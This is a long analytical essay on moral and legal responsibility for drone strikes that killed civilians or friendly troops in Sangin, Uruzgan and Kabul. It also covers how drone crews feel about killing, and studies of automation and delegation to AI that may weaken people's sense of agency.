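| Sensor operator | The video, in most detail | Where the camera and laser point | Speak up, or move the laser off the target |
| Intelligence coordinator | The video and the analysts' messages | What to pass to the pilot | Pass on a doubt |
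| Video analysts | The video, often without the radio | Whether to report a man, a child or a rifle | Type a warning |
| Ground controller | What the troops and aircrews report | How to describe the target to the crew | Call an abort |
| Ground commander | Intelligence, and everyone else's reports | Whether to strike | Withhold or withdraw approval |
| Lawyer | The rules of engagement, and the facts others supply | Nothing directly, but advises the commander | Advise against it |

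A commander's approval allows the pilot to fire but does not remove the pilot's duty to refuse an obviously unlawful order. At Sangin nothing looked unlawful, because the pilot believed that three people were shooting at Marines and the Marines' own headquarters had asked for the strike. The right to refuse is useful only to a pilot who has a reason to use it, and the analyst's reason for doubt had reached California but not the pilot.

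The sensor operator has the last chance to divert the missile, because moving the laser spot can send it into empty ground. At Sangin, the squad heard that the missile would hit in 17 seconds.

### Four hours in Uruzgan

The people at Sangin could say they had been rushed, but a year earlier another Predator crew had watched three vehicles for more than three and a half hours before a strike that killed civilians.

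On 21 February 2010, a US Special Forces team landed with 30 Afghan soldiers and police near Kohd, a village in Uruzgan province, to look for a bomb factory. Intercepted radio calls suggested that Taliban fighters were gathering to attack them. An AC-130, a crewed gunship, then found three vehicles driving towards the village. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) follows the next few hours through transcripts of what a drone's crew said in the ground station and over the radio.

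The ground controller, who was with the Special Forces team, said at once that "those vehicles are bad" and that they would have to work on getting "enough to engage". The rules of engagement allowed the team to strike people who showed hostile intent, meaning a threat of imminent force. Under those rules, imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". In practice, everyone took this to mean that they needed to see weapons. The gunship's crew could not see any, so they asked for the Predator, which had a better camera.

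The Predator's crew in Nevada began tracking the vehicles at 05:10 and within two minutes reported "definite tactical movement". At 05:37, video analysts in Florida reported at least one child. The sensor operator swore and demanded to know where. The pilot complained that the analysts were quick to see children but not rifles. When the passengers stopped to pray, the pilot took this as proof that they were Taliban. During that stop, the crew and the analysts both mistakenly identified weapons.

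The vehicles then turned west, away from the team. The crew and the controller discussed whether the passengers were fleeing or circling round to attack from the side, but never whether they might be ordinary travellers.

At 07:38 the pilot told the controller that the analysts could see 21 men of fighting age and two "possible children". The analysts' original report had not said "possible". The controller asked whether the children were teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator suggested about twelve years old, the pilot passed on "adolescents", and the analysts agreed. By 07:40, though nothing on the ground had changed, the controller had said that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

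At 08:46 two Kiowa helicopters destroyed all three vehicles. By then the vehicles were at least 12 kilometres from the team (Holder gives 12 in one passage and 21 in another). The passengers were unarmed Hazaras, a minority that the Taliban had persecuted, who were travelling together in the dark for safety. Village elders counted 23 dead and American investigators 15 or 16.

Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated the strike, found fault at almost every level. According to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), the drone's crew reported inaccurately and ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. The ground commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going. Higher command posts failed to give the commander the evidence that the vehicles posed no threat. McHale still found no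 breach of the rules of engagement or the laws of war.

General Stanley McChrystal, the top commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers, including battalion and brigade leaders, and admonished two junior ones. The official announcement did not name them. A reprimand usually ends an officer's career, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). McChrystal referred the drone's crew to the Air Force for a separate investigation. The U.S. Air Force's *US Air Force Statement on Civilian Casualty Incident on Feb. 21, 2010* (2010) acknowledged errors in communication and decision-making but noted that its drone had not released any weapons. That fact does very little to settle who was responsible, because the ground commander had relied on the crew's descriptions for most of the morning.

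Holder argues that people who had already decided to strike treated the rules as a checklist of weapons, men of fighting age and a threatening route. This gave them a reason to interpret doubtful evidence as support for a strike. In Holder's view, they did not knowingly describe children as fighters, but they had no incentive to ask who the passengers were. Holder admits that one transcript cannot show how common this is. The radio intercepts may instead have convinced everyone, so that they would have interpreted the video the same way under any rules, but in either case nobody was looking for evidence that they were wrong.

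### Eight hours in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, American forces were evacuating people through Kabul airport. Three days earlier, a bombing there had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans. General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, said in a press briefing that there had been more than 60 reports of imminent threats in the 36 hours before the strike, several of which mentioned a white Toyota Corolla (U.S. Central Command, 2021).

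At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla stopped at a compound that the Americans associated with ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. As many as six Reapers were watching the place. A strike cell, the team that assessed targets and directed strikes, followed the car for eight hours. Its members saw men exchange a bag, unload jugs and later load the boot with what they took to be explosives. At 4:53 p.m. a single Hellfire missile hit the car in a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed Ahmadi, two other men and seven children.

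The U.S. Air Force's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a one-page summary of the classified report, attributes the civilian deaths in that day's strike to errors in execution, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. It says that those responsible broke no law and believed they were stopping an attack. For the investigation, Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people under oath, including 22 who had taken part directly.

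Air & Space Forces Magazine's *'Confirmation Bias' Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* reports two details that are hard to reconcile with the length of the surveillance. The support team operating the drones could give the strike cell in Qatar extra context only through a secure chat. Careful study of the video also showed signs of a child in the compound two minutes before the strike.

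McKenzie told reporters that this "was not a rushed strike", but also that the team had lacked "the luxury of time". Both statements could be true. The cell was following several threats at once and feared the car could reach the airport within moments. Even so, eight hours was long enough to ask one person to argue that the driver was harmless. Said recommended a procedure to reduce confirmation bias, better sharing of information and better checks for civilians.

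In remarks reported by Doornbos (2021), Said left punishment to the commanders, calling it "commander business". McKenzie had already declared himself "fully responsible for this strike and its tragic outcome". He was also one of the two commanders the Pentagon asked to decide on discipline, according to DroneDJ's *Pentagon won't punish troops in wrongful Kabul drone strike* (2021). They found no grounds for penalising anyone, and the defence secretary accepted this in December, as Human Rights Watch (2021) noted. The Pentagon's spokesman blamed "a breakdown in process" and ruled out negligence, misconduct and poor leadership.

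Being answerable also means giving an honest explanation within a reasonable time. The military knew by 2 a.m. on the morning after the strike that civilians had died, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan drone* (2023). The Pentagon did not officially acknowledge the deaths until mid-September.

### What if the pilot had been on board?

Crews who sit in their aircraft have made very similar mistakes. In June 2014, a B-1B bomber killed five American soldiers and one Afghan soldier. The investigating officer concluded that the key people "collectively failed to effectively execute the fundamentals" and had not understood their equipment's capabilities, according to FEDweek's *Poor Communication, Execution Led to 'Friendly Fire' Incident*. After an AC-130 attacked a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, the head of Central Command said that neither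 the crew nor the troops on the ground had fully known what the other could see. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leadership Failures at Many Levels* reports that investigators called it "unreasonable" for the commanders to have thought the hospital a lawful target. U.S. Central Command (2009) examined fighting in Farah province that included strikes by F/A-18 jets, and attributed civilian deaths there to a failure to detect that civilians were present.

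A pilot on board can also fire based on someone else's description of the target, and a commander can approve a strike without seeing it. Putting the pilot on the ground therefore does not create the chain.

Uruzgan allows a closer comparison, because a drone, a crewed gunship and crewed helicopters all dealt with the same vehicles. The gunship could not confirm any weapons, and by 05:31 its commander was warning that it was almost out of fuel, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. The drone stayed, and the helicopter crews arrived at the end. They were physically closest to the passengers but probably knew the least about them, and they attacked vehicles that others had been describing as hostile for hours.

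Moving the pilot to the ground seems to have mattered most by giving people more time. Hours of watching give them longer to discover a mistake and less excuse for missing it, but also longer to interpret what they see to fit what they already believe.

Holder, Minor and Mair (2018), in *Targeting Legality*, note that a drone needs more people than a conventional military aircraft, and that governments like drones partly because more people scrutinize each operation. They argue that this arrangement diffuses accountability. That is plausible, although people working at keyboards also leave records. Because a recorder had been running in the ground station, investigators of the Uruzgan strike could show exactly when the description "child" changed to "adolescent".

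A pilot in Nevada cannot claim to have fired in fear, but the crew acts on behalf of troops on the ground, who can often claim to have been afraid. In all three cases someone believed that Americans were about to die, so even people who were in no danger themselves felt the urgency.

These comparisons cannot show which kind of aircraft makes such mistakes more often, since investigators looked into these strikes because they had gone wrong.

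### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to say who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. He was writing about government officials, but a drone strike is a good example.

Dividing the work is sensible, because an analyst in a quiet room should be better than a lieutenant under fire at judging which way a gun is pointing. But at Sangin, the squad knew where it was, the analyst knew which way the figures were firing, and nobody knew both. Anyone who did would probably have stopped the strike.

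The pilot, Huff and the captain at the base could each have stopped the strike, which ought to have made it safer than if only one of them could. But each could treat the others' silence as reassurance, and a second check adds little if the person doing it relies on the first. The pilot could assume that the Marines knew where their own people were, and the Marines could take the pilot's report of muzzle flashes as a sighting of the enemy.

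In Uruzgan, nobody had the job of asking whether the passengers might be civilians. The crew looked for weapons, the analysts counted people, and the controller reported to the commander. Each could have asked anyway, and the crew had the most reason to, because the analysts had told them about a child.

After the Kabul strike, General McKenzie said he accepted full responsibility, but nobody was penalized. A general's role carries responsibility for everything the command does, although this does not mean the general deserves blame for each mistake. But if that responsibility leads to no public explanation, penalty or change of command, it is not clear what accepting it involved.

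A person's blame for a strike doesn't shrink just because others share in it, even when 22 people are involved. If the pilot and the controller in Uruzgan could each have prevented the strike by taking the report of a child seriously, each is to blame for not doing so, and neither is less to blame because of the other. The number of people matters when it affects what each of them knew or could do. The analyst at Sangin had an excuse because the information about the strike was on a radio that the analyst couldn't hear, and the same excuse would have applied if only two people had been in the chain.

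Everyone can also act fairly reasonably and still produce a terrible result. The Pentagon's phrase "breakdown in process" may accurately describe the Kabul strike. But somebody designed that process, chose to connect the support team by chat alone, and approved it for use in a crowded city.

### Three routes in law

Prosecutors can charge an individual with a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians. For wars between states only, it also makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the expected military advantage. The United States has not joined the treaty, but the statute's definitions are a useful guide to how the crimes work.

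Both definitions include a mental element, meaning what the accused must have intended or known. Suppose a commander orders a strike on a van that seems to be full of fighters but is carrying a family. The commander intended to hit the van but did not intend to attack civilians. Under article 32 of the statute, a mistake of fact excuses a person if it removes the required mental element, and this one does. An honest mistake therefore usually falls outside the crime. The court would not have to find the strike acceptable to acquit the commander.

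The mistake may not even need to be reasonable. In *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, Talbert and Wolfendale describe the legal scholar Adil Haque's argument that someone who never considers whether civilians are present also lacks the required intent, and must go free. Yasmin Naqvi, another scholar they discuss, would add a test of what a reasonable commander would have believed after a good-faith effort to check. But the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the case of General Stanislav Galić that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

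Ordinary military law can cover more conduct. Under American law, a service member who kills through culpable negligence can be guilty of manslaughter, and neglecting a duty is also an offence. Newman's finding that nobody at Sangin was "culpably negligent or derelict" closely matches the terms of these offences. An honest belief is a much weaker defence to a charge of carelessness, because careless people usually hold their beliefs honestly.

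Command responsibility allows a court to convict a superior for crimes by subordinates. Under article 28 of the Rome Statute, the commander must have had effective control over them, must have known or should have known about the crimes, and must have failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a lower standard than the one applied to the person who fires. But the rule requires a crime by subordinates, so if the crew and the strike cell are cleared because they made an honest mistake, their general cannot be convicted under it. McKenzie could therefore call himself "fully responsible" without admitting to anything a court could try him for.

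State responsibility seems better suited to a strike with many contributors, because a victim's government does not have to establish which analyst typed what or prove that any individual was guilty. Under the rules summarised in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, a state answers for the conduct of its armed forces even when they exceed their orders, and it must make full reparation for any breach.

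It does have to show that the state broke a rule, and killing civilians by mistake does not always break one. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify their target and to limit harm to civilians, and if they did, the deaths may be lawful. The dispute is then about whether the checks were good enough, and the state that made the strike usually has most of the evidence. Said found no violation at Kabul, but even before that finding McKenzie had talked about ex gratia payments, which a government makes without accepting that it owes them. The United States also made condolence payments after Uruzgan.

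### Do "honest errors" excuse too much?

The legal standard for convicting someone of a war crime is deliberately high. The philosophers Matthew Talbert and Jessica Wolfendale think American officials also use it as a moral excuse. When a spokesman calls a strike a tragic or honest mistake, listeners are meant to conclude that the deaths are regrettable but nobody is to blame.

Their argument starts from the view that a victim can fairly blame someone whose conduct shows too little regard for the victim's welfare, even if that person had no wish to do harm. A person who hurts someone by accident may deserve blame if a more considerate person would have noticed the danger.

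They then apply this to organisations, using the political scientist Neta Crawford's distinction between genuine accidents and "systemic collateral damage". A genuine accident is one that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Deaths are systemic when an organisation's weapons, rules and habits make similar accidents likely to keep happening. As evidence, Crawford notes that civilian deaths rose and fell as American forces changed their rules of engagement, which suggests that many were preventable.

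Talbert and Wolfendale argue that the armed forces also produce some of the ignorance later used as an excuse. Commanders have often investigated civilian deaths badly or covered them up, so crews do not learn how often strikes go wrong. The organisation splits information between people who cannot see each other's part. It also fails to investigate known gaps in its knowledge, such as how confirmation bias affects the choice of targets. If a force would not accept such failings in a foreign army that was endangering American civilians, tolerating them when other civilians are in danger shows a lack of regard for those civilians. Talbert and Wolfendale call this standard the Principle of the Moral Equality of Non-combatants, and conclude that "few if any" civilian deaths from drone strikes are honest mistakes that excuse those involved.

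This is a persuasive criticism of the organisation. The battalion at Sangin had made it harder for analysts to interrupt a strike, and then an analyst's doubt did not reach the pilot. It would be odd for the same organisation to plead that the pilot did not know. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* makes a related point about Kabul, arguing that a drone strike involves complex analysis and is quite unlike a soldier at a checkpoint firing on a speeding car.

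The argument is weaker when applied to the crew. Talbert and Wolfendale accept that a pilot may honestly and even reasonably believe that a target is military, but they say that whether this fully excuses the pilot depends on how people higher up formed their judgements. That seems wrong. If superiors hid or scrambled the information, that strengthens the pilot's excuse and weakens their own. A crew can act only on what it knows or could find out, and blaming it for other people's failures that it could not have discovered would not make the next crew more careful.

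Hindsight is also a problem. An investigator can replay two minutes of video many times, knowing there is a child in it. The Air Force's summary of the Kabul inquiry says that what is clear now was "understandably less so in real-time". The Air Force has an interest in saying this, but it is true.

Some crews are still to blame when judged by what they could reasonably know. The pilot at Sangin bears fairly little blame, having fired at the request of the troops' own headquarters without hearing about the analyst's doubts, though the misread flashes count somewhat against the pilot. The crew in Uruzgan bears much more. They had the report of a child, more than three hours to consider it and a direct line to the analysts, and they weakened the report before passing it on. Talbert and Wolfendale describe drone pilots as mostly acting on information from others, but this crew was supplying information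 to others.

Sangin also complicates their claim about disregard for foreigners. The dead were Americans, and Newman still blamed miscommunication and found nobody culpable. This suggests that some of these failings come from haste and poor organisation, and would endanger anyone under the camera. Sangin doesn't refute the principle, since the principle is about civilians, and Smith and Rast had volunteered for a dangerous job. The analysts' training made an exception for women and children, so on paper civilians had a protection that the two men did not.

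Talbert and Wolfendale want the armed forces to accept blame publicly for mistaken deaths, even when they cannot assign it to one person, and to apologise to the families. They do not want automatic liability for every such death, because it would fall on people who were not at fault. In 2010 Vice Admiral William McRaven apologised in person to the relatives of five Afghans whom American forces had killed by mistake, and offered them two sheep, a local way of asking for forgiveness. Talbert and Wolfendale admire the gesture but think it is far from enough without changes to how the military chooses its targets.

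## Do crews on the ground feel less responsible?

The crew of the drone over Uruzgan had more than three hours to think about a report of a child, and passed on a weaker version of it. This would not surprise many critics of drones, who suspect that people who fight from a control room at home, with software doing part of the work, don't feel fully responsible for the deaths they cause.

Distance might make crews feel less responsible by making the people on the screen seem unreal, and automation might do so by letting crews believe that the machine made the decision. These effects could occur separately, since a Reaper pilot can fly by hand from another continent and an airline captain can watch an autopilot from on board.

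Feeling responsible is also different from being responsible. Pilots are to blame for a careless strike even if they feel nothing afterwards, and they may deserve no blame for a death that nobody could have foreseen, even if it gives them nightmares. The feeling matters mainly because people who have it are probably more likely to check a doubtful report or refuse to fire.

### The cubicle warrior

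Royakkers and van Est (2010), in *The cubicle warrior*, argue that fighting from behind a screen weakens operators' moral restraint so much that they can no longer reasonably be held responsible for their decisions. A "cubicle warrior" is someone who controls an armed robot from a computer, safe from injury and far from the enemy. The controls resemble those of a computer game, and one young drone pilot told the writer P. W. Singer, "It's like a video game."

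Royakkers and van Est think this teaches operators to see the enemy as less than human. It leads to what the psychologist Albert Bandura called moral disengagement, in which people act without the guilt that would normally stop them. An operator who half believes the killing is a game isn't fully aware of its consequences, so Royakkers and van Est conclude that the operator fails the knowledge condition for responsibility.

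The evidence cited about drone crews consists mostly of quotations. The cited studies link moral disengagement to support for military attacks, but they don't show that operating a Reaper causes moral disengagement.

It is also doubtful that disengagement makes a pilot less responsible. A pilot who fires a missile at a house knows that the people inside will probably die, even without picturing it vividly. Most accounts of responsibility require only that a person could have known what might follow. If full awareness were necessary, hardly any artillery crew would have been responsible for where its shells landed. A pilot who gets used to seeing people as blips may also be partly to blame for the habit, or the instructors who encouraged it may be.

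Being close to the fighting does not guarantee restraint either. Royakkers and van Est themselves cite a 2006 US Army survey in which fewer than half of soldiers and marines in Iraq agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. Seventeen per cent thought troops should treat all civilians as insurgents. Respondents who were angry, anxious or grieving were more likely to say they had mistreated civilians, and a drone crew in Nevada has fewer reasons to be frightened or vengeful.

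The paper also discusses a proposal to reduce crews' stress by showing them more abstract pictures of the battlefield. Royakkers and van Est object that this "photo shopping" would dehumanise the enemy further, and they seem right. But the proposal is hard to reconcile with their main claim, because crews who already felt that they were playing a game would not need more abstract pictures.

### What the camera can restore

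*Drones, information technology, and distance* (Coeckelbergh, 2013) begins with the crew of the Enola Gay, who saw a blinding light and a mushroom cloud over Hiroshima but did not see the people they had killed. Coeckelbergh at first seems to make the same case as Royakkers and van Est. In a fist fight, each person sees the other's face and fear, so it is hard to forget that the opponent is human. Spears, guns and bombers each remove the attacker further from that experience. Coeckelbergh cites the psychologist Dave Grossman, who found that killing becomes harder and more traumatic as the victim gets closer.

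Drone cameras partly counter the effect of distance, which on this account should make killing easier than ever, because crews spend far more time watching than attacking. Over days or weeks, a crew may see a man eat with his family and play with his children, and begin to imagine his life. Coeckelbergh calls this "empathic bridging" and thinks it restores some of the knowledge lost through distance. A Reaper pilot told the New York Times, "I see mothers with children, I see fathers with children."

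Coeckelbergh grants that bridging the distance to their targets does not generally stop crews from killing. His argument also relies on press interviews, and he calls for closer study of what crews do and feel.

Crews can also watch people for hours and misjudge them. The crew in Uruzgan saw the passengers stop to pray and took it as proof that they were Taliban. Video can make a crew feel sympathy or suspicion, and what they already believe about the people on the screen probably affects which they feel.

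### What crews say

Lieutenant Colonel Joseph Campo, an Air Force pilot who had flown F-16s, Predators and Reapers, interviewed 111 drone pilots and sensor operators from thirteen American squadrons. All had killed people from a ground station. None thought operating a drone was like playing a video game. They averaged 2.4 hours of gaming a week, so they had some basis for comparison.

Campo's results count against the idea that distance numbs crews, but they don't support all of Coeckelbergh's account. If watching someone for a long time creates a bond, crews who had done so should have reacted more strongly to killing that person, but Campo found no appreciable difference between them and other crews. High-definition video made no difference either. The strongest reactions came after strikes in which friendly troops had been in danger or the crew had harmed or nearly harmed civilians. However,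 Campo studied reactions to strikes that had taken place, so sympathy could still have led crews to delay or avoid other strikes.

All the crew members worked at a great distance, but some were more affected than others. Sensor operators reported negative reactions more often than pilots did, and people who had never deployed to a war reported them more often than those who had. Former transport and reconnaissance crews found killing harder than former fighter and bomber pilots did. Crew members who felt unprepared to kill were more likely to react badly the first time. Preparation and experience may therefore matter at least as much as distance.

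More than 20 per cent of those interviewed had both positive and negative feelings about the same strike. About 4 per cent (probably four or five people) had opted out of a strike to avoid killing, and half of them had tried to hide it from their leaders. They evidently felt the decision to fire was partly their own, but didn't expect their superiors to welcome a refusal.

British crews gave a similar impression. Peter Lee, who wrote a book about them, says in The Psychologist that he interviewed 45 serving crew members, 21 former ones and 24 spouses and partners, and found the crews acutely aware of what their actions meant. He had originally assumed that drone operators must be morally disengaged.

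Written recollections are rarer. Scott Swanson, who fired the first missile in October 2001, published an account thirteen years later. In *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury*, Enemark quotes his description of a body thrown into the air by the blast, an image that "remains burned into my memory". Swanson had killed from farther away than anyone using a drone before him, and he could still see what had happened.

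These accounts make it hard to believe that most crews treat killing as a game. But neither Campo nor Lee interviewed a comparable group of pilots who had killed from a cockpit, so the accounts don't show that crews feel as responsible as they would on board. Someone who has stopped caring may also be reluctant to admit it to an interviewer, particularly a lieutenant colonel.

### Mental health and moral injury

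Researchers have also compared drone crews' mental health with that of other military personnel, most usefully other pilots. Enemark cites a study by Otto and Webber covering 2003 to 2011, which found that American drone operators had psychological problems at about the same rate as pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan.

Other figures are harder to compare. A study by Chappelle and colleagues, also cited by Enemark, found that 4.3 per cent of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators had symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), compared with 10 to 18 per cent of military personnel returning from deployment. But many people in the second group had been in physical danger, which can itself cause trauma. The review *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* reports that 8.2 per cent of US Army drone operators in one study developed PTSD within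 24 months. It concludes that drone operators have PTSD about as often as some combat troops, and sometimes more often. The Army and Air Force figures measure different things, so they do not show that either group is worse off.

In *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016) gave questionnaires to 41 Israeli drone operators, most of whom had watched battlefield scenes. The operators' mean scores for depression and anxiety were well below the levels used for diagnosis. A few operators could still have been seriously ill, and the sample is too small to show how common that is.

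PTSD is a poor measure of how responsible someone feels. A person may develop it after watching a massacre they could do nothing to prevent, while someone who accepts full responsibility for a strike but believes it was justified may have no symptoms.

Moral injury relates more directly to whether crews feel responsible. It is the lasting harm people suffer when they do or witness something that violates their deeply held values. According to *The War You Never Leave* (2025), drone crews are exposed to it because they must keep the camera on the target after a strike. They may see people carry away bleeding survivors or gather bodies into blankets.

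Enemark gives three reasons why remote killing might cause moral injury. The camera can make the victim seem human again, and crews move quickly and repeatedly between war and home. They are also in no physical danger, so they can't tell themselves that they killed to save their own lives. Brandon Bryant, a former sensor operator, rejected the label of PTSD in an interview and described the problem as "more moral injury". Bryant had done the job as well as possible and still felt spiritually harmed by it. Enemark aims to draw attention to this risk rather than measure it.

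Air Force psychologists have since surveyed about 380 drone personnel. In *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026) asked them about six types of combat event, the support they received from colleagues and leaders, and moral injury. Events that involved non-combatants or a sense of responsibility had some of the strongest links to moral injury. Overall, exposure to combat events had about twice the effect of social support. Support from leaders helped mainly against feelings of betrayal.

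The link between feeling responsible and moral distress is partly built into the questions, because an event that made someone feel responsible is almost bound to be associated with moral distress. That makes it weaker evidence that crews feel responsible and suffer for it. The link was also strongest for distress about things that people had witnessed, rather than about their own conduct. Colon Rivera and colleagues do not give rates of moral injury or compare drone personnel with crews of other aircraft. They also point out that the people worst affected may have been more likely to leave.

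### How far away is the decision?

In 1998, a US Navy officer in the Arabian Sea launched cruise missiles at a place in Afghanistan, about 500 miles away, where Osama bin Laden was supposed to be. Bin Laden had planned to go there, but he changed his plans on the road when his companions said they preferred Kabul. The missiles took hours to arrive, and nobody could redirect them.

In E-International Relations' *Human Judgment in Remote Warfare*, Joseph Chapa uses this case to argue that writers on drones have been measuring the wrong distance. Chapa thinks the distance that matters most is between the battlefield and the point at which a person can apply judgment to what is happening there, and calls it "phronetic distance", after Aristotle's word for practical wisdom. By this measure, a Reaper pilot 7,000 miles away is much closer than the naval officer, because the pilot can see that the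 target has moved or that someone else has arrived, and can hold fire. The troops who killed bin Laden in 2011 were closer still, because they could walk through the building and react to what they found.

Chapa interviewed 31 Reaper crew members and support staff in March 2019, and several described using this judgment. One crew was supporting troops under fire when the ground controller sent the coordinates for an attack. The sensor operator thought something was wrong. The crew checked and told the controller, "you gave us a 9-line for yourself", meaning the attack instructions were for the controller's own position.

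Another pilot remembered objecting to three strikes that would have been legal, and the controller agreed to wait each time. The same pilot said that crews need not fire when told to, because "the weapon is ultimately our responsibility". These pilots' behavior did not match the philosopher Robert Sparrow's earlier suggestion that operators who are out of danger would be more likely to wait for orders and follow them.

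Campo heard 22 such stories. In each, someone had directed the crew to strike, but the crew felt something was not right, investigated, and recommended or demanded a different course. All 22 people believed they had probably prevented civilian casualties or other unintended damage.

Chapa also interviewed a captain who had experience of both kinds of aircraft. While flying a crewed surveillance plane over Afghanistan, the captain watched two people who analysts said were planting a bomb under a road. The crew had doubts and repeatedly delayed the attack. When the suspects walked up to two adults, the difference in size showed that they were children, who had been pulling sticks out of a culvert to let the water flow. The captain thought it would be even easier to intervene from a Reaper, where the pilot is responsible for the weapon as well as the camera.

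This is a good argument that drone crews are often responsible, whatever they feel. Distance is a weak excuse for people with so much control over a strike. They can see a good deal, they have time, and they can refuse. The sensor operator may even be able to steer the missile away before it lands.

But a crew can be close in Chapa's sense and still judge badly. The Uruzgan crew made matters worse even though it could see the vehicles and question the analysts. Interviews may also capture more of the cases where crews intervened, because crews who should have intervened but didn't may never find out. Chapa intended the interviews to provide first-hand perspectives and did not try to estimate how often crews push back.

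A crew's judgment has other limits. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded coalition forces in Afghanistan, warned that people watching a flat picture think they know what is going on when they don't. E-International Relations also quotes crews who said their commanders supported pilots who held fire. Chapa notes, however, that other countries buying these aircraft may not give their crews the same independence.

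### The moral buffer

The worry about automation is that a crew with plenty of opportunity to use its own judgment may let a machine judge instead. The engineer Mary Cummings called this possibility a "moral buffer" in 2006. As Royakkers and van Est explain it, software that advises on an attack can distance operators from their actions, so that they tell themselves the machine made the decision.

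Royakkers and van Est apply the idea to an "ethical governor", a program intended to stop a robot from making unlawful attacks. Such a program might prevent some terrible mistakes, but it might also lead an operator to assume that any attack it doesn't block is acceptable, and so to think less carefully about those attacks.

A buffer could also make commanders feel less responsible. Filler describes how confidence scores and layers of procedure can act as a "moral car wash", after which leaders feel that an attack was "technically authorized rather than personally owned". A general who approves a strike based on a score could feel this way whether or not the aircraft has a pilot on board.

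Some evidence from outside the armed forces suggests that people use machines this way. Scientific American reports that, in experiments with thousands of people, participants were more likely to cheat when they delegated a task to AI, particularly if they didn't have to explicitly ask it to cheat. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, people who involved an AI in deciding how much money to give someone gave significantly less. Those who considered the AI more responsible were also more likely to involve it.

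It is hard to know how much of this would apply to a ground station. Participants in these experiments could gain money by behaving badly, whereas a pilot gets no such reward for hitting the wrong house. Participants could also choose whether to involve the AI, while a Reaper crew has to use the equipment it is given.

### Measuring the feeling of control

When researchers ask people how responsible they feel, some give the answer that makes them look best. Psychologists therefore also use an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of having caused an event by one's own action.

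In a typical test, a person presses a key, hears a tone a moment later, and estimates the time between the two. People tend to give shorter estimates when they chose to press the key than when something else moved their finger, an effect known as intentional binding. Researchers treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency, because most people don't know that their guesses about time reflect it.

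Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used this method to study automation in a simulated aircraft. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular flying expertise, watched their aircraft follow a route. When another aircraft got in the way, someone or something had to choose a new heading, enter it and put it into effect. The researchers varied who did what:

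- The participant chose the heading, dialled it in and pressed a button to engage it.
- The computer chose the heading, and the participant dialled it in and pressed the button.
- The computer chose the heading and entered it, and the participant only pressed the button.
- The computer did everything while the participant watched.

After a delay of 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had worked. Participants estimated the delay each time. After nine trials at each level of automation, they also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

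The more the computer did, the longer the delay seemed and the less people felt that they had caused the manoeuvre. The first three arrangements would all satisfy a rule that a human must press the button, but people who only pressed it felt less involved than people who also chose the heading. If this applies to weapons, requiring a person to pull the trigger will not be enough to make them feel that the decision was theirs.

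The indirect measure and the ratings agreed closely, with an average correlation of −0.84. However, each person's correlation came from only four points, one for each level of automation, so it is weaker evidence than its size suggests. When the computer did everything, participants timed the delay from a light and a sound rather than from their own button press, which made that condition a slightly different task.

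Berberian and colleagues found that automation had a significant effect on the estimates at delays of 1.5 and 2.25 seconds, but not at the shortest delay. The two longer delays are similar to some of those on a drone's satellite link. However, the experiment did not compare people who worked with a delay to people who worked without one, so it doesn't show that a slow link weakens the feeling of control.

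A low sense of agency may also be accurate, because the people who watched the computer do everything had not caused the manoeuvre. The result would be more worrying if they could have intervened and still felt they had no part in it.

### Six options, or one

Software can narrow down the options instead of making the decision itself. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects people who supervise a drone. They recruited 280 people online and kept 274 in the final sample. Participants didn't need experience with drones, or any knowledge of weapons, because the drone in the experiment delivered parcels.

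Each participant watched ten 40-second flight videos. In each one, the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather, and a sound alerted the participant. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Any that an AI system had marked as unsafe were greyed out, which left six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the participant's group. Participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all.

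The AI was simulated and always left the correct action available in the first nine rounds. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone would experience at least one failure. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate how responsible they, the system and its developer were.

People who could select only one action felt less responsible than each of the other groups. They also tended to feel that they had known less and done less to cause the crash. Surprisingly, there was no significant difference between having two options and having six. An earlier experiment described in the review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* had found a more gradual pattern, in which people's sense of agency was strongest when they had the most alternatives, weaker with a medium number, and weakest with one.

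The drone became safer only when its supervisors had a single option, which also made them feel less responsible. These participants made the best decisions and made them faster, while narrowing the choice from six actions to four or two did not significantly improve accuracy.

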